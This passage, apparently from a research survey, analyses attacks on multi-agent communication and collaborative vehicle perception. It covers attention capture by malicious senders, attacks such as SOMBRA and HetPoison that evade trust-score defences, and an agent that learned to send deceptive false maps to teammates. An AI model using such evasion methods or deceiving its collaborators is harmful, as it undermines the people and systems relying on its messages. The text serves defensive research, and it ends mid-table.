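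The experiment does not compare averaging with attention. With two agents, the honest one receives only one message, which has a weight of one in CommNet's average and would have the same weight under a softmax. The malicious sender therefore already has the maximum possible weight, and the loss of 27 percentage points comes from slightly altering the content of its messages.

An adversary could apply the same method to TarMAC, where following the gradient would also change the key. A key that matches the malicious agent's own query might also match its teammates' queries if the queries are similar enough. However, the gradient might mostly change the value, as in vision transformers.

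An adversary without access to a team's parameters can try to learn a substitute for them. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, by Wu, Ye and colleagues, describes an adversary that records the robots' observations, messages and actions, and trains networks to imitate their behaviour. It then uses these copies to learn which bits of a 16-bit message to flip. In one pursuit task, flipping any number of bits at random hardly affected the reward, while the learned changes lowered it. This adversary is stronger than a malicious sender because it alters messages in transit and sees what every robot sees. But a malicious sender could use similar copies to estimate how its teammates respond to different keys.

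Binary messages would stop a sender from capturing attention by lengthening its key, since every key would have a length of 4 if its 16 digits stood for +1 and −1. The sender could still match the sign of each entry in a receiver's query. For a query of length 4 with normally distributed entries, this gives a score of about 3.2. If all other scores were zero, the sender would get about 86% of the weight in a team of five and 56% in a team of 20.

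### Deception in a team that adds up its messages

One agent's messages can badly harm even a team with no attention mechanism. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained cooperative teams and then replaced one member with an agent trained to maximize only its own reward. The other agents' policies stayed fixed while the new agent learned how to act and what to send.

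The team communicates through a graph neural network, which passes vectors between agents within a certain range and relays them over several hops. Before a final nonlinear step, receiver i obtains

$$c_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big(\sum_{j} [S^k]_{ij}\, x_j\Big) H_k$$

Here x is the vector each agent sends, and H is a learned matrix, with a separate one for each number of hops k. S is a matrix whose entries are 1 for pairs of agents in range and 0 otherwise, so the entries of its k-th power count the k-hop routes between two agents. Blumenkamp and Prorok allow either a sum or an average at each hop, but their formula uses a sum. It has no keys or queries and does not divide messages by the size of the team.

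The next table gives the average return per agent. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the cooperative agents and the second for the self-interested one.

| Task | Agents | All cooperative | Self-interested agent cannot send | Self-interested agent can send | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all free cells | 6 | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
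| Cover one side of a divided area | 6 | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reach assigned goals | 16 | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

The self-interested agent's return more than doubled on every task when it could send messages. Its messages reduced the cooperative agents' return by 22% and 27% on the coverage tasks, and by 68% on the goal task, which had the largest team. One sender among 16 can therefore do great damage without receiving any attention weight. The tasks differ too much to show how the damage depends on team size, but a sum does not dilute one sender's message as an average does. If message vectors have a maximum length B, one sender can change a one-hop sum by up to 2B in a team of any size. A designer who removes attention for safety would therefore need to choose its replacement carefully.

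Blumenkamp and Prorok examined what the agents were sending by training another network to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. The cooperative agents' messages decoded to roughly what they had seen. On the coverage tasks, the self-interested agent's messages decoded to false maps of the cells already covered. It was not rewarded for harming the team or for lying. It learned to deceive because the agents competed for the same cells. In an environment where they did not compete, its messages made no difference.

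The last column shows results when the premise that the receivers never met hostile messages in training no longer holds. Once the cooperative agents resumed training alongside the self-interested agent, they regained most of what they had lost, and the self-interested agent earned less than it had when it could not send messages. This shows that a team can learn to resist a deceiver it has trained with. The frozen filter in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* had also learned to resist a particular attack, and it became much less effective once that attack changed.

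### Compromising an agent that already has most of the attention

A malicious sender does not need to capture attention if its teammates already give it most of their weight. Suppose the adversary changes only an agent's value and leaves the honest key in place. If values have length at most B, the agent's influence on a receiver is 2wB, where w is the weight the honest key obtains. The N weights sum to one, so the influence averaged over all the senders the adversary might have compromised is 2B/N. This average is the same as if the receiver weighted all senders equally, but attention distributes the influence unequally among them.

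Suppose the values in the team of A, B and C again lie between −6 and 6. An adversary that doesn't change the keys can move C's aggregated message over a range of 7.98 by compromising A, but only 2.94 by compromising B. C's own message accounts for a range of 1.08. The three ranges average 4, which is the range each agent would have if C weighted all three messages equally.

An adversary that compromises a random agent would thus gain nothing from attention on average, and would have less influence than under averaging if receivers gave their own messages more than an equal share. An adversary that can choose its agent benefits from any concentration of the weights. The choice of agent matters even more when the adversary makes small changes to the whole message. In the earlier calculation for a team of 20, a sender with a weight of 0.5 was about 50 times as influential as one with a weight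 of 0.005. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* selected its malicious agents at random, so its experiments do not test how much an adversary could gain by choosing its agent well.

Some evidence suggests that communication in trained teams is concentrated in a minority of channels. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied T2MAC and I2C, two methods in which agents learn whether to communicate with each teammate. Under T2MAC, 30% of the channels between pairs of agents carried nearly 70% of the communication. On average, these channels were each used about 5.4 times as often as the others.

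Ma and colleagues developed a training method, DMAC, to spread communication more evenly. It first trains an adversary with one decision-maker for every pair of agents, or 36 for a team of nine. At each time step, every decision-maker receives features of its two agents and their neighbours and decides whether to block the channel between them. The adversary earns more reward when the team earns less and when the adversary blocks fewer channels, so it learns which channels matter most. DMAC then retrains the communication policy while this adversary blocks channels, which forces the agents to use other routes.

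After this training, T2MAC's communication in StarCraft II was more even. The busiest channel had been used 5.8 times as often as the quietest, and the ratio fell to 2.8, with almost no change in the total amount of communication. Ma and colleagues then attacked the messages in two ways, with random messages and with a learned attack that aimed to minimise the team's reward. These are the resulting success rates in per cent for T2MAC, where the message filter is the one from *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*:

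| Training and attack | StarCraft II, 9 agents | Navigation, 7 agents | Traffic junction, 10 agents | Predator-prey, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 81.2 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 88.6 |
| Ordinary, random messages | 32.1 | 37.7 | 43.6 | 39.1 |
| Ordinary, learned attack | 27.8 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| With message filter, learned attack | 33.2 | 39.8 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| With DMAC, learned attack | 60.4 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 66.3 |
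| With DMAC, no attack | 83.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 90.7 |

DMAC recovered more than half of the success lost under attack in every task and slightly improved performance without an attack. I2C gave similar results. On the traffic junction, random messages did more damage than the learned attack.

These results support the idea that concentration makes a team fragile, but they do not show that concentration caused the losses, because Ma and colleagues did not target the busiest channels. Agents trained with blocked channels may also cope better simply because they have learned to rely on their own observations. How often two agents communicate also differs from an attention weight, since a rare message may affect the receiver more than messages sent at every step.

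Even if DMAC made the attention weights in a TarMAC team perfectly equal, it would remove only the attacker's advantage from choosing which agent to compromise. The compromised agent could still send a key unlike any its honest policy would produce, and so draw attention weight away from the other agents.

A few senders can also have most of the influence without attention, as with the few cars whose large vectors dominated CommNet's average. Sometimes the task makes one sender indispensable. In one of the StarCraft II battles in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, only a scouting unit knows where the enemy is, and its two teammates have to learn this from its messages. An adversary who compromised the scout would control the only useful information, whatever rule the team used to combine messages.

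### Choosing messages by their gradient

Standen and colleagues developed a way to identify the messages that influence an agent most. For each message a victim receives, they compute how strongly a loss depends on each entry, add up the absolute values, and alter the messages with the largest totals. They use the same totals to decide which agent to attack and when. Their adversary intercepts messages on the way to a single victim, so it can alter several senders' messages in combination, which one malicious sender cannot do.

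Standen and colleagues tested the attack on teams that share their raw observations and on RIAL, in which agents choose each message from a small fixed set. Neither method uses attention, so the results show only how much an adversary gains in general from choosing messages well. In the published summary, they report that their full attack was the most effective in half of 30 scenarios, where it outperformed the alternatives by an average of 42%.

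Message choice alone had a modest effect. On the small traffic junction with shared observations, one version of the attack lowered the reward from −1.33 to −7.52 with randomly chosen messages and to −9.82 with the highest-ranked ones. On the large junction, with up to 20 cars, ranking gave no advantage over random choice. The reward there was −218.4 with ranked messages and −227.7 with random ones.

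The attack's goal mattered far more. The version just described pushed the victim toward the action it rated worst. When the attack only tried to make the victim choose a different action, the reward on the large junction was about −31, compared with −28.2 without an attack. Some attacks of this kind changed the victim's action at practically every attacked step but caused hardly any additional collisions. In the navigation task, several attacks improved the team's performance. An adversary can therefore control what a receiver does without doing much harm, so a study of attention capture would have to report the team's reward as well as the captured weight.

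RIAL resisted the attacks much better, at least partly because of its message format. Each message was two numbers, each either +1 or −1, so any two valid messages were at least a distance of 2 apart. The adversary could move a message by at most 1, which is no more than halfway to another valid one. Standen and colleagues suggest that receivers could replace an altered message with the nearest valid one, which would remove small changes. An adversary would then have to substitute a different valid message, which a malicious sender can already do.

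In TarMAC, the gradient ranking would find senders that already have substantial weight but miss most opportunities for capture, because a message with almost no weight also has almost no gradient. To find them, an adversary would have to try very different keys or, like Lovisotto and colleagues, work with the scores before the softmax.

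## One attacker among vehicles that share sensor features

Studies of connected vehicles can isolate the effect of the message-combining rule better than the attacks on reinforcement-learning teams did. The vehicles share one narrow task, detecting objects on the road, and a researcher can run the same attack against several combining rules.

In collaborative perception, each vehicle converts its laser scan into a feature map, a grid seen from above in which every cell holds a vector of learned features. It broadcasts this map along with its position. The receiver converts incoming maps to its own coordinates, merges them with its own map in a step called fusion, and runs a detector on the result. Fusion allows a car to detect a pedestrian behind a truck if another car has a clear view. A malicious sender in this setting is a compromised vehicle with valid credentials that alters its map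 before broadcasting it.

### Dilution in V2VNet

In 2021, Tu and colleagues attacked V2VNet, which fuses maps with a graph neural network whose nodes average the messages they receive. They also tried plain mean pooling of the maps and graph networks that use a median or softened median instead of a mean. One attacker had white-box access and could change each entry of its map by at most 0.1. Random changes of that size had no effect. The table gives average precision out of 100, the kind of measure used earlier for DETR. A detection counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is above 0.7. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

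| Fusion rule | No attack: 2 / 4 / 6 vehicles | One attacker: 2 / 4 / 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 82.09 / 89.25 / 92.43 | 0.90 / 12.93 / 41.77 |
| Graph network, mean | 82.19 / 89.93 / 92.94 | 7.55 / 52.31 / 76.18 |
| Graph network, median | 82.11 / 87.12 / 90.75 | 12.8 / 67.70 / 86.30 |
| Graph network, soft median | 82.19 / 89.67 / 92.49 | 21.53 / 61.37 / 84.99 |

In these trained models, one attacker did less damage under every rule as the number of vehicles grew. Tu and colleagues attribute this dilution to the attacker's shrinking weight in the average, but their results with several cooperating attackers suggest that weight is only part of the explanation. When attackers made up half of the vehicles, precision in the averaging graph network rose from 7.55 with two vehicles to 28.31 with four and 35.13 with six, although the attackers' combined weight stayed the same.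 Additional honest vehicles presumably also help by viewing the same objects from more angles.

With six vehicles, the attack lowered precision by 51 points for mean pooling but only 17 for V2VNet's original fusion, although both use averaging. The learned layers around the averaging step can therefore matter as much as the averaging itself. The same limit of 0.1 also allows a larger relative change when a model's features are small, and separately trained models may have features on different scales.

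The median did better than the mean under attack, but about two to three points worse without an attack in the larger teams. The usual median of one or two messages equals their mean, so the five-point gap between the two methods at two vehicles probably comes from differences in training or implementation.

Training against the attack helped much more than changing the fusion rule. With four vehicles, it raised precision under one attacker from 52.31 to 90.00 and did not reduce precision when there was no attack. The model trained this way scored 75.28 even when three of the four vehicles were malicious. This supports the earlier point that a team's vulnerability depends on whether its training included hostile messages.

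The comparison shows that averaging dilutes the attacker's influence, but it did not include an attention rule, so it does not show whether attention would have done better or worse. The attack also used little computation, taking one gradient step per video frame and starting from the previous frame's changes. A stronger attack might have done more damage in the larger teams.

### Attention without a separate key

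Many later systems use attention to fuse feature maps. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical calculation, which each receiver repeats for every cell of the grid. It is TarMAC's formula with the receiver's vector for that cell as the query and each sender's vector as both key and value. A malicious sender therefore can't choose its key and its content separately. But each cell has its own weights, so the sender can capture attention in a few cells and behave normally elsewhere.

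The attacker also has to guess much less than in TarMAC. The receiver broadcasts its own feature map, so the attacker already has the receiver's queries from the previous frame, which are a fraction of a second old.

On the other hand, the receiver's own vector is a strong competitor, because it matches itself perfectly. If x is a vehicle's vector for the cell and has C components, the ratio between the weight that receiver r gives the malicious sender m and the weight it gives its own vector is

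$$\frac{\alpha_{rm}}{\alpha_{rr}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{x_r\cdot x_m-|x_r|^2}{\sqrt{C}}\right)$$

If the malicious vector is no longer than the receiver's, it can't get more weight than the receiver's own vector, so it gets at most half of the total. It can get equal weight only by being an exact copy of the receiver's vector, which would do little harm. TarMAC lacks this protection because an agent's key need not match its own query.

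A malicious sender can copy the receiver's vector and add harmful content at a right angle to it. The addition doesn't change the attention score, so the message gets as much weight as the receiver's own, however large the addition is. Lengthening the copied part raises the weight further. If the receiver's own score is 5, making the copied part 50% longer raises the sender's score to 7.5 and gives its message about 12 times the weight of the receiver's own.

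Scaling up a whole vector strengthens its content and, if its score is positive, also increases its weight. Suppose five messages all score 2 and one sender doubles its vector. Its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.65, so its contribution to the fused vector grows 6.5 times, whereas under averaging it would only double.

The result is different in cells where the receiver sees nothing. If its query vector there is close to zero, the attention weights are nearly equal, and no key of ordinary size could take most of the weight there. Whether empty cells have vectors near zero depends on the trained network.

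### Captured attention among 50 vehicles

Wang and colleagues designed an attack called SOMBRA for this kind of fusion. It has one loss that pushes the detector toward reporting no objects and another that increases the attacker's average attention weight over all cells. The attacker knows the model and receives the victim's broadcasts, but not those of the other vehicles. For an attack that raises the attacker's score by Δ, they derive a limit on its weight that has the same form as the earlier formula for capture, with Δ in place of the score. The rise in the score is limited too:

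$$\Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert x_r\rVert_1}{\sqrt{C}}$$

where ε is the largest change to any entry and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the receiver's entries. The limit on the weight assumes that all messages start with about the same score. If the others score lower than the attacker did originally, the attacker can exceed the limit.

To test whether a large team would dilute the attack, Wang and colleagues simulated a traffic jam of 50 vehicles, in which an equal share of attention is 0.02. With the attention loss, the attacker's average weight was above 0.25 at ε = 0.01 and above 0.9 at ε = 0.1. These weights, more than 12 and 45 times an equal share, are direct evidence of attention capture. Without the attention loss, the weight stayed closer to an equal share. As in the image experiments, an attack aimed only at the output failed to capture most of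 the weight it could have.

The changes may be larger than the values of ε suggest. Wang and colleagues use ε as the learning rate for ten optimisation steps, so an entry could change by up to ten times ε in total. Their formula fits this larger change better. With 384 components, the number they use to plot the limit, reaching a weight of 0.9 would require the receiver's score for its own vector to be at least about 190 if each entry changed by 0.1 in total, but only about 1.9 if each changed by 1.

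The main experiments used OPV2V, a simulated dataset with two to five connected vehicles per scene. The next table shows success rates in per cent for SOMBRA and for the loss from an earlier attack in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024). An attack on one object succeeds if that object disappears and there are at most two false detections. An attack on all objects succeeds if the receiver detects nothing. In the single-object attacks, the receiver could see the target with its own sensor.

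| Fusion model | One object: earlier loss | One object: SOMBRA | All objects: earlier loss | All objects: SOMBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 15.26 | 99.61 | 0.05 | 99.95 |
| CoAlign | 1.07 | 99.12 | 0.00 | 99.76 |
| Where2comm | 2.58 | 78.21 | 0.00 | 55.24 |
| V2VAM | 99.80 | 97.37 | 99.95 | 100.00 |

The contrast exaggerates what attention capture adds. On CoAlign, the earlier loss almost never removed its target cleanly, but it produced so many false detections that mean average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.05. Under SOMBRA, it fell only to 0.89. An attack could therefore ruin detection without a loss aimed at attention, and SOMBRA's advantage was mainly in control and stealth.

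SOMBRA also uses a different removal loss, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the attention loss, but a separate test with two to five vehicles does. All the plotted removal rates are above 97%, with or without the attention loss. The clearest difference was on Where2comm with five vehicles, where the share of frames with no detections fell from nearly 100% to below 80% without the attention loss. In small teams, the attacker evidently had enough influence already. That would make sense, because an equal share of the weight is a half or a third in a team of two or three, so amplifying it matters little.

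In the traffic jam, SOMBRA made AttFusion miss 99% of objects, compared with 57% under the earlier loss and 40% with no attack. Where2comm missed 71%, 28% and 25%, respectively. These two models missed many objects among 50 vehicles even without an attack, so dilution also weakened the honest messages.

V2VAM missed only 2% without an attack but 97% when attacked with the earlier loss, so its weakness doesn't depend on the attention loss. Besides using attention, it takes the largest value that any vehicle sends for each entry and adds it to the fused features. One sender can raise this maximum as easily among 50 vehicles as among two. Wang and colleagues think this maximum is probably why V2VAM preserves honest signals and is also so easy to attack.

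When SOMBRA computed changes on one of three models (AttFusion, CoAlign or V2VAM) and the victim used another, the changes still removed every object in more than 99% of frames. Tu and colleagues had found almost no transfer between separately trained versions of V2VNet unless they first trained the substitute to imitate the victim's features. Wang and colleagues attribute SOMBRA's success to its focus on the attention mechanism. The broadcast query may help, since an attacker can align its vector with the victim's without knowing the victim's parameters. But the attack also needs its harmful content to transfer, and the broadcast query does not explain why it did.

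### The same attack on three fusion rules

All four models in the SOMBRA experiments use attention, so there is no averaging model to compare them with. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) included V2VNet alongside two attention models. Its attack, PosePert, makes a real vehicle appear 0.5 to 2 metres from its true position. PosePert simulates laser reflections from a car in the false position, computes the corresponding features and puts them in the attacker's feature map.

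The full attack multiplies these features by 2 for the attention models and by 3 for V2VNet, then adds corrections from a network trained separately for each model, so its results aren't comparable across fusion rules. Results are comparable for two simpler versions, one using the simulated features at normal strength and the other an ordinary gradient attack. The table gives the percentage of 300 OPV2V cases in which the detected box had an IoU above 0.5 with the attacker's false box.

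| Attack | AttFusion (attention) | CoBEVT (transformer) | V2VNet (graph network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient attack | 14.0 | 15.1 | 9.0 |
| Simulated features at normal strength | 41.7 | 62.0 | 67.7 |

The gradient attack barely worked, so it offers little basis for comparison. It did not increase the average IoU with the false box for any model, and some of its successes probably occurred because a slightly shifted box overlaps the true one anyway.

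With simulated features, AttFusion was clearly the most resistant. The gap between CoBEVT and V2VNet is only about 1.5 standard errors if the cases are independent. Doubling the strength of the attacker's features raised its success against AttFusion only to 59.3%, still below the 67.7% against V2VNet at normal strength. One possible reason is that an AttFusion receiver matches its own vector perfectly, which favours it over a sender whose features have ordinary length. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that V2VNet's message passing amplifies manipulated features. V2VNet is an averaging control only if its nodes average incoming messages, as they did in the version Tu and colleagues attacked.

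These comparisons don't show that attention generally amplifies or reduces an attacker's influence. Averaging dilutes a small perturbation, and an attacker that targets attention can keep its weight from being diluted. But under the same attack, which didn't target attention, one attention model did much better than V2VNet and the other did about as well. The fair comparison proposed earlier for reinforcement-learning teams could be run here by using SOMBRA against AttFusion and the strongest available attack against a version of AttFusion retrained with averaging.

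Such a test would need strong attacks, because ordinary gradient attacks can make attention look safer than it is. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, studied fleets whose vehicles have different sensors and networks. Three of their five systems, HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, fuse each cell separately with attention. The usual object-removal loss depends only on cells where the detector should report an object, so its gradient was zero for over 99% of the attacker's message. On HEAL and STAMP, a gradient attack with conventional step sizes did less damage than random noise. Their attack, HetPoison, trains a network in advance to change whole neighbourhoods of cells together. It reduced STAMP's average precision from 0.899 to 0.063, while a carefully tuned gradient attack reduced it to 0.136.

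### Trust scores in LUCIA

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, LUCIA, that keeps attention but reduces the weight of vehicles whose maps differ from the rest. It shrinks each map by averaging blocks of cells, normalises it, and adds up its distances from all the other maps. If D is this total, vehicle i gets the trust score

$$T_i = 1-\frac{e^{D_i}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{D_l}}$$

LUCIA multiplies each attention score by the sender's trust before the softmax, multiplies the resulting weight by the trust again, and rescales the weights to sum to one:

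$$\alpha'_{rj} = \frac{T_j\,e^{T_j s_{rj}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}T_l\,e^{T_l s_{rl}}}$$

A vehicle with zero trust gets no weight, however well its vector matches the query. The defence needs no retraining and took about a millisecond per frame.

Wang and colleagues report that, against SOMBRA, the attacker always had a trust score of 0 and the honest vehicles a score of 1. LUCIA kept the targeted object detected in 86% to 95% of frames, depending on the model, when the victim could see the object, and in 38% to 72% when the victim depended on others to see it. Excluding the attacker also discards its real sensor data, and the attacker may have been the only vehicle that could see the object.

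The fractions that the trust formula subtracts from 1 always add up to 1, so at most one vehicle can have zero trust. Two equally unusual attackers would each keep a score of at least 0.5. With two vehicles in total, both have the same distance and therefore the same trust, so the scores don't show which one is malicious. *GLST* (2026), a study of defences against several attackers, reports that when two attackers disguised their changes, LUCIA's average trust was 0.62 for malicious vehicles and 0.68 for honest ones, with heavily overlapping scores.

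LUCIA also gives each vehicle a single trust score for its whole map, although attention works cell by cell. PosePert changes about 50 of roughly 140,000 cells, which lowered the attacker's average trust on AttFusion only from 0.509 to 0.494. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean cases, LUCIA detected 7% to 10% of the full attacks on the three OPV2V models. Zhang and colleagues caught at least 96% by comparing only the cells around each detected object. This local check worked mainly because the full attack enlarges its features, and it caught only 9% to 15% of attacks that used features of normal strength.

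*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) found the same pattern with other attacks. LUCIA detected SOMBRA well because SOMBRA changes the whole map, but LUCIA separated malicious from honest vehicles poorly when the attack changed only the area around a target. An attacker is therefore harder to detect if it captures attention only where an object should be than if it tries to capture attention everywhere.

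Wang and colleagues tested an attacker that knew about LUCIA and replaced its own map with an exact copy of the victim's before making small changes. LUCIA still preserved the targeted object in at least 87% of frames on three of the four models, and in 56% on V2VAM. HetPoison later got past LUCIA more often by learning to keep its altered features statistically similar to normal ones. On STAMP, it removed objects with a success rate of 32.5% despite the defence, compared with 2.0% when its training didn't enforce this similarity.

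*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack that tries to lower an honest vehicle's trust score so that defences, including LUCIA, give it less weight. The attack does the most harm when that vehicle contributes a view that no other vehicle has. Under LUCIA's formula, any distrust that shifts to an honest vehicle also raises the combined trust of the others.

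Checks based on agreement have trouble with areas that only one vehicle can see. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that messages are most useful in the areas the receiver can't see, where it also can't verify them. The paper's attack agrees with the victim wherever the victim has good evidence and changes features elsewhere. It got past two agreement-based defences at rates approaching 100%, without access to the victim's model. The paper also proposes a defence that additionally follows objects over time and flags those that appear, jump or vanish abruptly. This defence rejected more than 90% of such attacks, using evidence that the attention weights in a single frame do not contain.

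## When learned weights turn away from a bad teammate

Training can teach an attention-based team to discount a bad sender, whereas averaging gives a broken robot and a reliable scout the same weight. In the example with teammates A, B and C, suppose B's messages are worthless and training has lowered the score between B's key and C's query to −4. B then gets 0.2% of C's attention weight, and a value of −6 from B moves C's aggregated message only from 5.28 to 5.26. Under averaging, the same value would move it from 3 to 0. If training reliably produced such weights, attention would make teams safer than averaging does.

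In TarMAC, this protection works only through the key, because the value does not affect the score. A malfunction that disturbs an agent's hidden state changes both its key and its value, so receivers could learn to give low scores to the keys that accompany bad content. A malicious sender, however, can pair an honest key with a false value. If B sends its honest key with the value −6, it keeps 24.5% of the weight and pulls C's aggregated message down to 2.52.

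### Faults that occur during training

Attention can learn to favour reliable agents if training includes unreliable ones. *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used a navigation task with three agents and three landmarks. One agent saw the landmarks' true positions, and the other two received inaccurate ones. In the "fixed" version, the reliable agent stayed the same throughout training. In the "alternating" version, it could change between episodes, and in the "dynamic" version, it was always the agent closest to the centre of the map.

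The FT-Attn system places attention in the critic, which evaluates the agents' actions during training. Each of the four attention heads compares a query computed from one agent's observation and action with keys computed from the other agents' observations and actions. The next table gives the average reward per episode; values closer to zero are better. MADDPG-M is an earlier method in which agents learn whether to share their observations.

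| Method | Fixed | Alternating | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observations shared, no selection | −39.95 | −51.42 | −60.98 |
| MADDPG-M | −39.73 | −43.34 | −43.91 |
| FT-Attn | −40.89 | −42.75 | −42.48 |
| Correct sharing built in | −39.26 | −43.44 | −41.25 |

Attention has no advantage when the reliable agent is always the same, because an ordinary network can learn to ignore the same two inputs. When the reliable agent changes, sharing everything fails, and attention does about as well as a team whose designers built in the correct sharing. Attention beats MADDPG-M by only 0.6 and 1.4 points.

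Geng and colleagues also plotted attention weights for teams of five with one to four reliable agents. The weights concentrated on the reliable agents but were uneven among them, which suggests that the critic also weighted agents by relevance. However, these plots come from the fixed version, so the critic may have learned which agents are reliable without learning to recognise a bad observation. It is also unclear how the selected information reaches the agents after training, because in the published update rule each policy depends only on the agent's own observation. The paper mentions hackers who take over robots, but the faults in its experiments are noisy observations that occur throughout training, and nobody adapts them to the defence.

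A more recent system, AACFT, handles agents that suddenly can no longer move, observe or communicate. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put attention in both the critic and the actor, the network that chooses an agent's actions. During training, they make random agents fail at random times. They also more often replay the experiences that the networks currently handle worst, which tend to come after a fault. They report that the trained teams cope with faults in any agent at any time.

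In the critic, attention should move away from a failed agent because its observation no longer means anything. But in the actor, Shi and colleagues leave the weight flexible because the failure can be important. In one example, three predators chase a prey, and the middle predator relays messages between the other two. If that one fails, the others lose contact and have to divide the work again, so they need to know about the failure. Giving a bad teammate no weight is therefore not always best.

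However, the networks' inputs identify failed agents, so the networks do not have to infer failure from suspicious content. When an agent fails, the system fills its observation in the critic's input with a fixed value and sets its action to zero. The actor's input labels the link to each teammate as normal, out of range or faulty. With such a label, even a team that averages messages could leave the failed agent out. A malicious sender would not label itself as faulty, so these results provide little evidence about attention capture.

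### Checking each message against the others

A receiver that has never seen a particular attack can still check whether a message fits what other agents report. In *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) use this check to set the weights instead of learning them from reward. Their method relies on nearby agents usually seeing related things.

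Each agent sends an encoding of its observation, with a mean and a standard deviation for every component. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, describes how encodings vary with position in honest teams. The receiver knows where each sender is relative to itself, so it can calculate how probable a set of messages would be if all the senders were truthful. It compares this with how probable the messages would be if one sender were lying. The lie may be plausible, such as an honest-looking view of some other place, or implausible, such as an encoding that no real observation would produce. For six agents and at most one liar, this gives 13 hypotheses, one in which everyone is truthful and two for each agent that might be lying.

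Bayes' theorem turns these comparisons into probabilities. The receiver's confidence c in a sender is the total probability of all the hypotheses in which that sender is truthful. These confidences then multiply the messages in a graph neural network layer:

$$f_i=\sigma\Big(H_0 z_i+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\frac{c_i(j)}{\sqrt{|\mathcal N_i|\,|\mathcal N_j|}}\;H_1 z_j\Big)$$

Here z is a sample from the distribution that a message describes, H₀ and H₁ are learned matrices, σ is a nonlinear function, and the vertical bars denote the number of agents within range, including the agent itself. If all N agents are in range, the divisor is N. The layer then averages the messages but can reduce each one's share.

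Mitchell and colleagues compare the confidences to attention weights, but unlike softmax weights, the confidences do not have to sum to one. A sender can never get more than its equal share of 1/N, so it cannot dominate what the receiver takes in. It could still try to make the receiver doubt an honest agent. This attack is also limited if the receiver allows for at most one liar, because its doubts about all the agents then add up to at most one. Suppose no contribution H₁z is longer than B. By replacing one message with another, a sender can change its own contribution by up to 2B/N. Each of the two messages can also remove at most one honest agent's worth of content, B/N, so the switch can change the honest agents' total contribution by up to another 2B/N. The sender's influence before the nonlinear step is therefore at most 4B/N, twice the figure for averaging. In a team of 20 this is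 0.2B, compared with almost 2B for a sender that gets nearly all the weight in a softmax.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter on six agents that each saw a small part of a picture and had to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. They distinguished four kinds of bad agent:

- A faulty agent has no goal.
- A naive attacker learns its messages without knowing that there is a filter.
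- A cautious attacker suspects a filter and stays within the normal range of messages.
- An omniscient attacker trains directly against the filter in use.

The table shows the honest agents' accuracy as a percentage; guessing would give about 50%. One of the simpler filters rejects overlong messages, and the other checks only whether each message is plausible by itself. A dash marks a combination without a reported result.

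| Filter | No bad agent | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 74.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 | – |
| Rejects overlong messages | 72.0 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 56.3 | – |
| Checks each message by itself | 74.5 | 72.7 | 73.3 | – | 54.0 |
| Gaussian process | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

The cautious attacker in the last row is the one that reduced accuracy to 54.0% under the second simple filter. Comparing its messages with those of other agents kept accuracy at 73.5%. The attacker could make each message look normal, but it couldn't change what the honest agents nearby reported.

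The defence works better when the receivers allow for as many attackers as the team contains. In a team of eight with two cautious attackers, accuracy was 57.8% when the receivers allowed for one attacker and 74.8% when they allowed for two. With three attackers, accuracy was 53.6% when the receivers allowed for two and 70.7% when they allowed for three.

### Attackers that know about the filter

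The experiments tested this filter against maliciously designed attacks, although *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* describes it as a defence against random attacks and says its performance against malicious ones is unclear. The naive, cautious and omniscient attackers all learned messages that harm the team, and the omniscient attacker trained against the defence itself. The filter was trained without access to any of their behaviour. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* also objects that the method applies only to attention-based communication, but the more important restriction is that messages must encode observations and receivers must know where the senders are. TarMAC learns its values from reward alone, so they may not relate to position in a way the filter could use.

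The omniscient attacker mostly avoided detection, and the filter removed only 15% of the extra loss that the same messages caused in an unprotected team. But the attacker had to send much milder messages to avoid detection. The naive attacker raised the honest agents' loss by 578% without a filter, while the omniscient attacker raised it by only 29% with one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter that barely reduces an honest team's performance can catch every attacker, because a capable attacker can imitate honest messages as closely as necessary. They therefore judge a filter by how much damage the strongest undetected attack can do.

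Their other experiment uses the coverage task in which Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent learned to send false maps. Six agents explore a grid. The next table gives the percentage of free cells the whole team has covered after 58 steps, when an ideal team would have finished.

| Team | Coverage after 58 steps |
|---|---|
| All cooperative, with filter | 70.4 |
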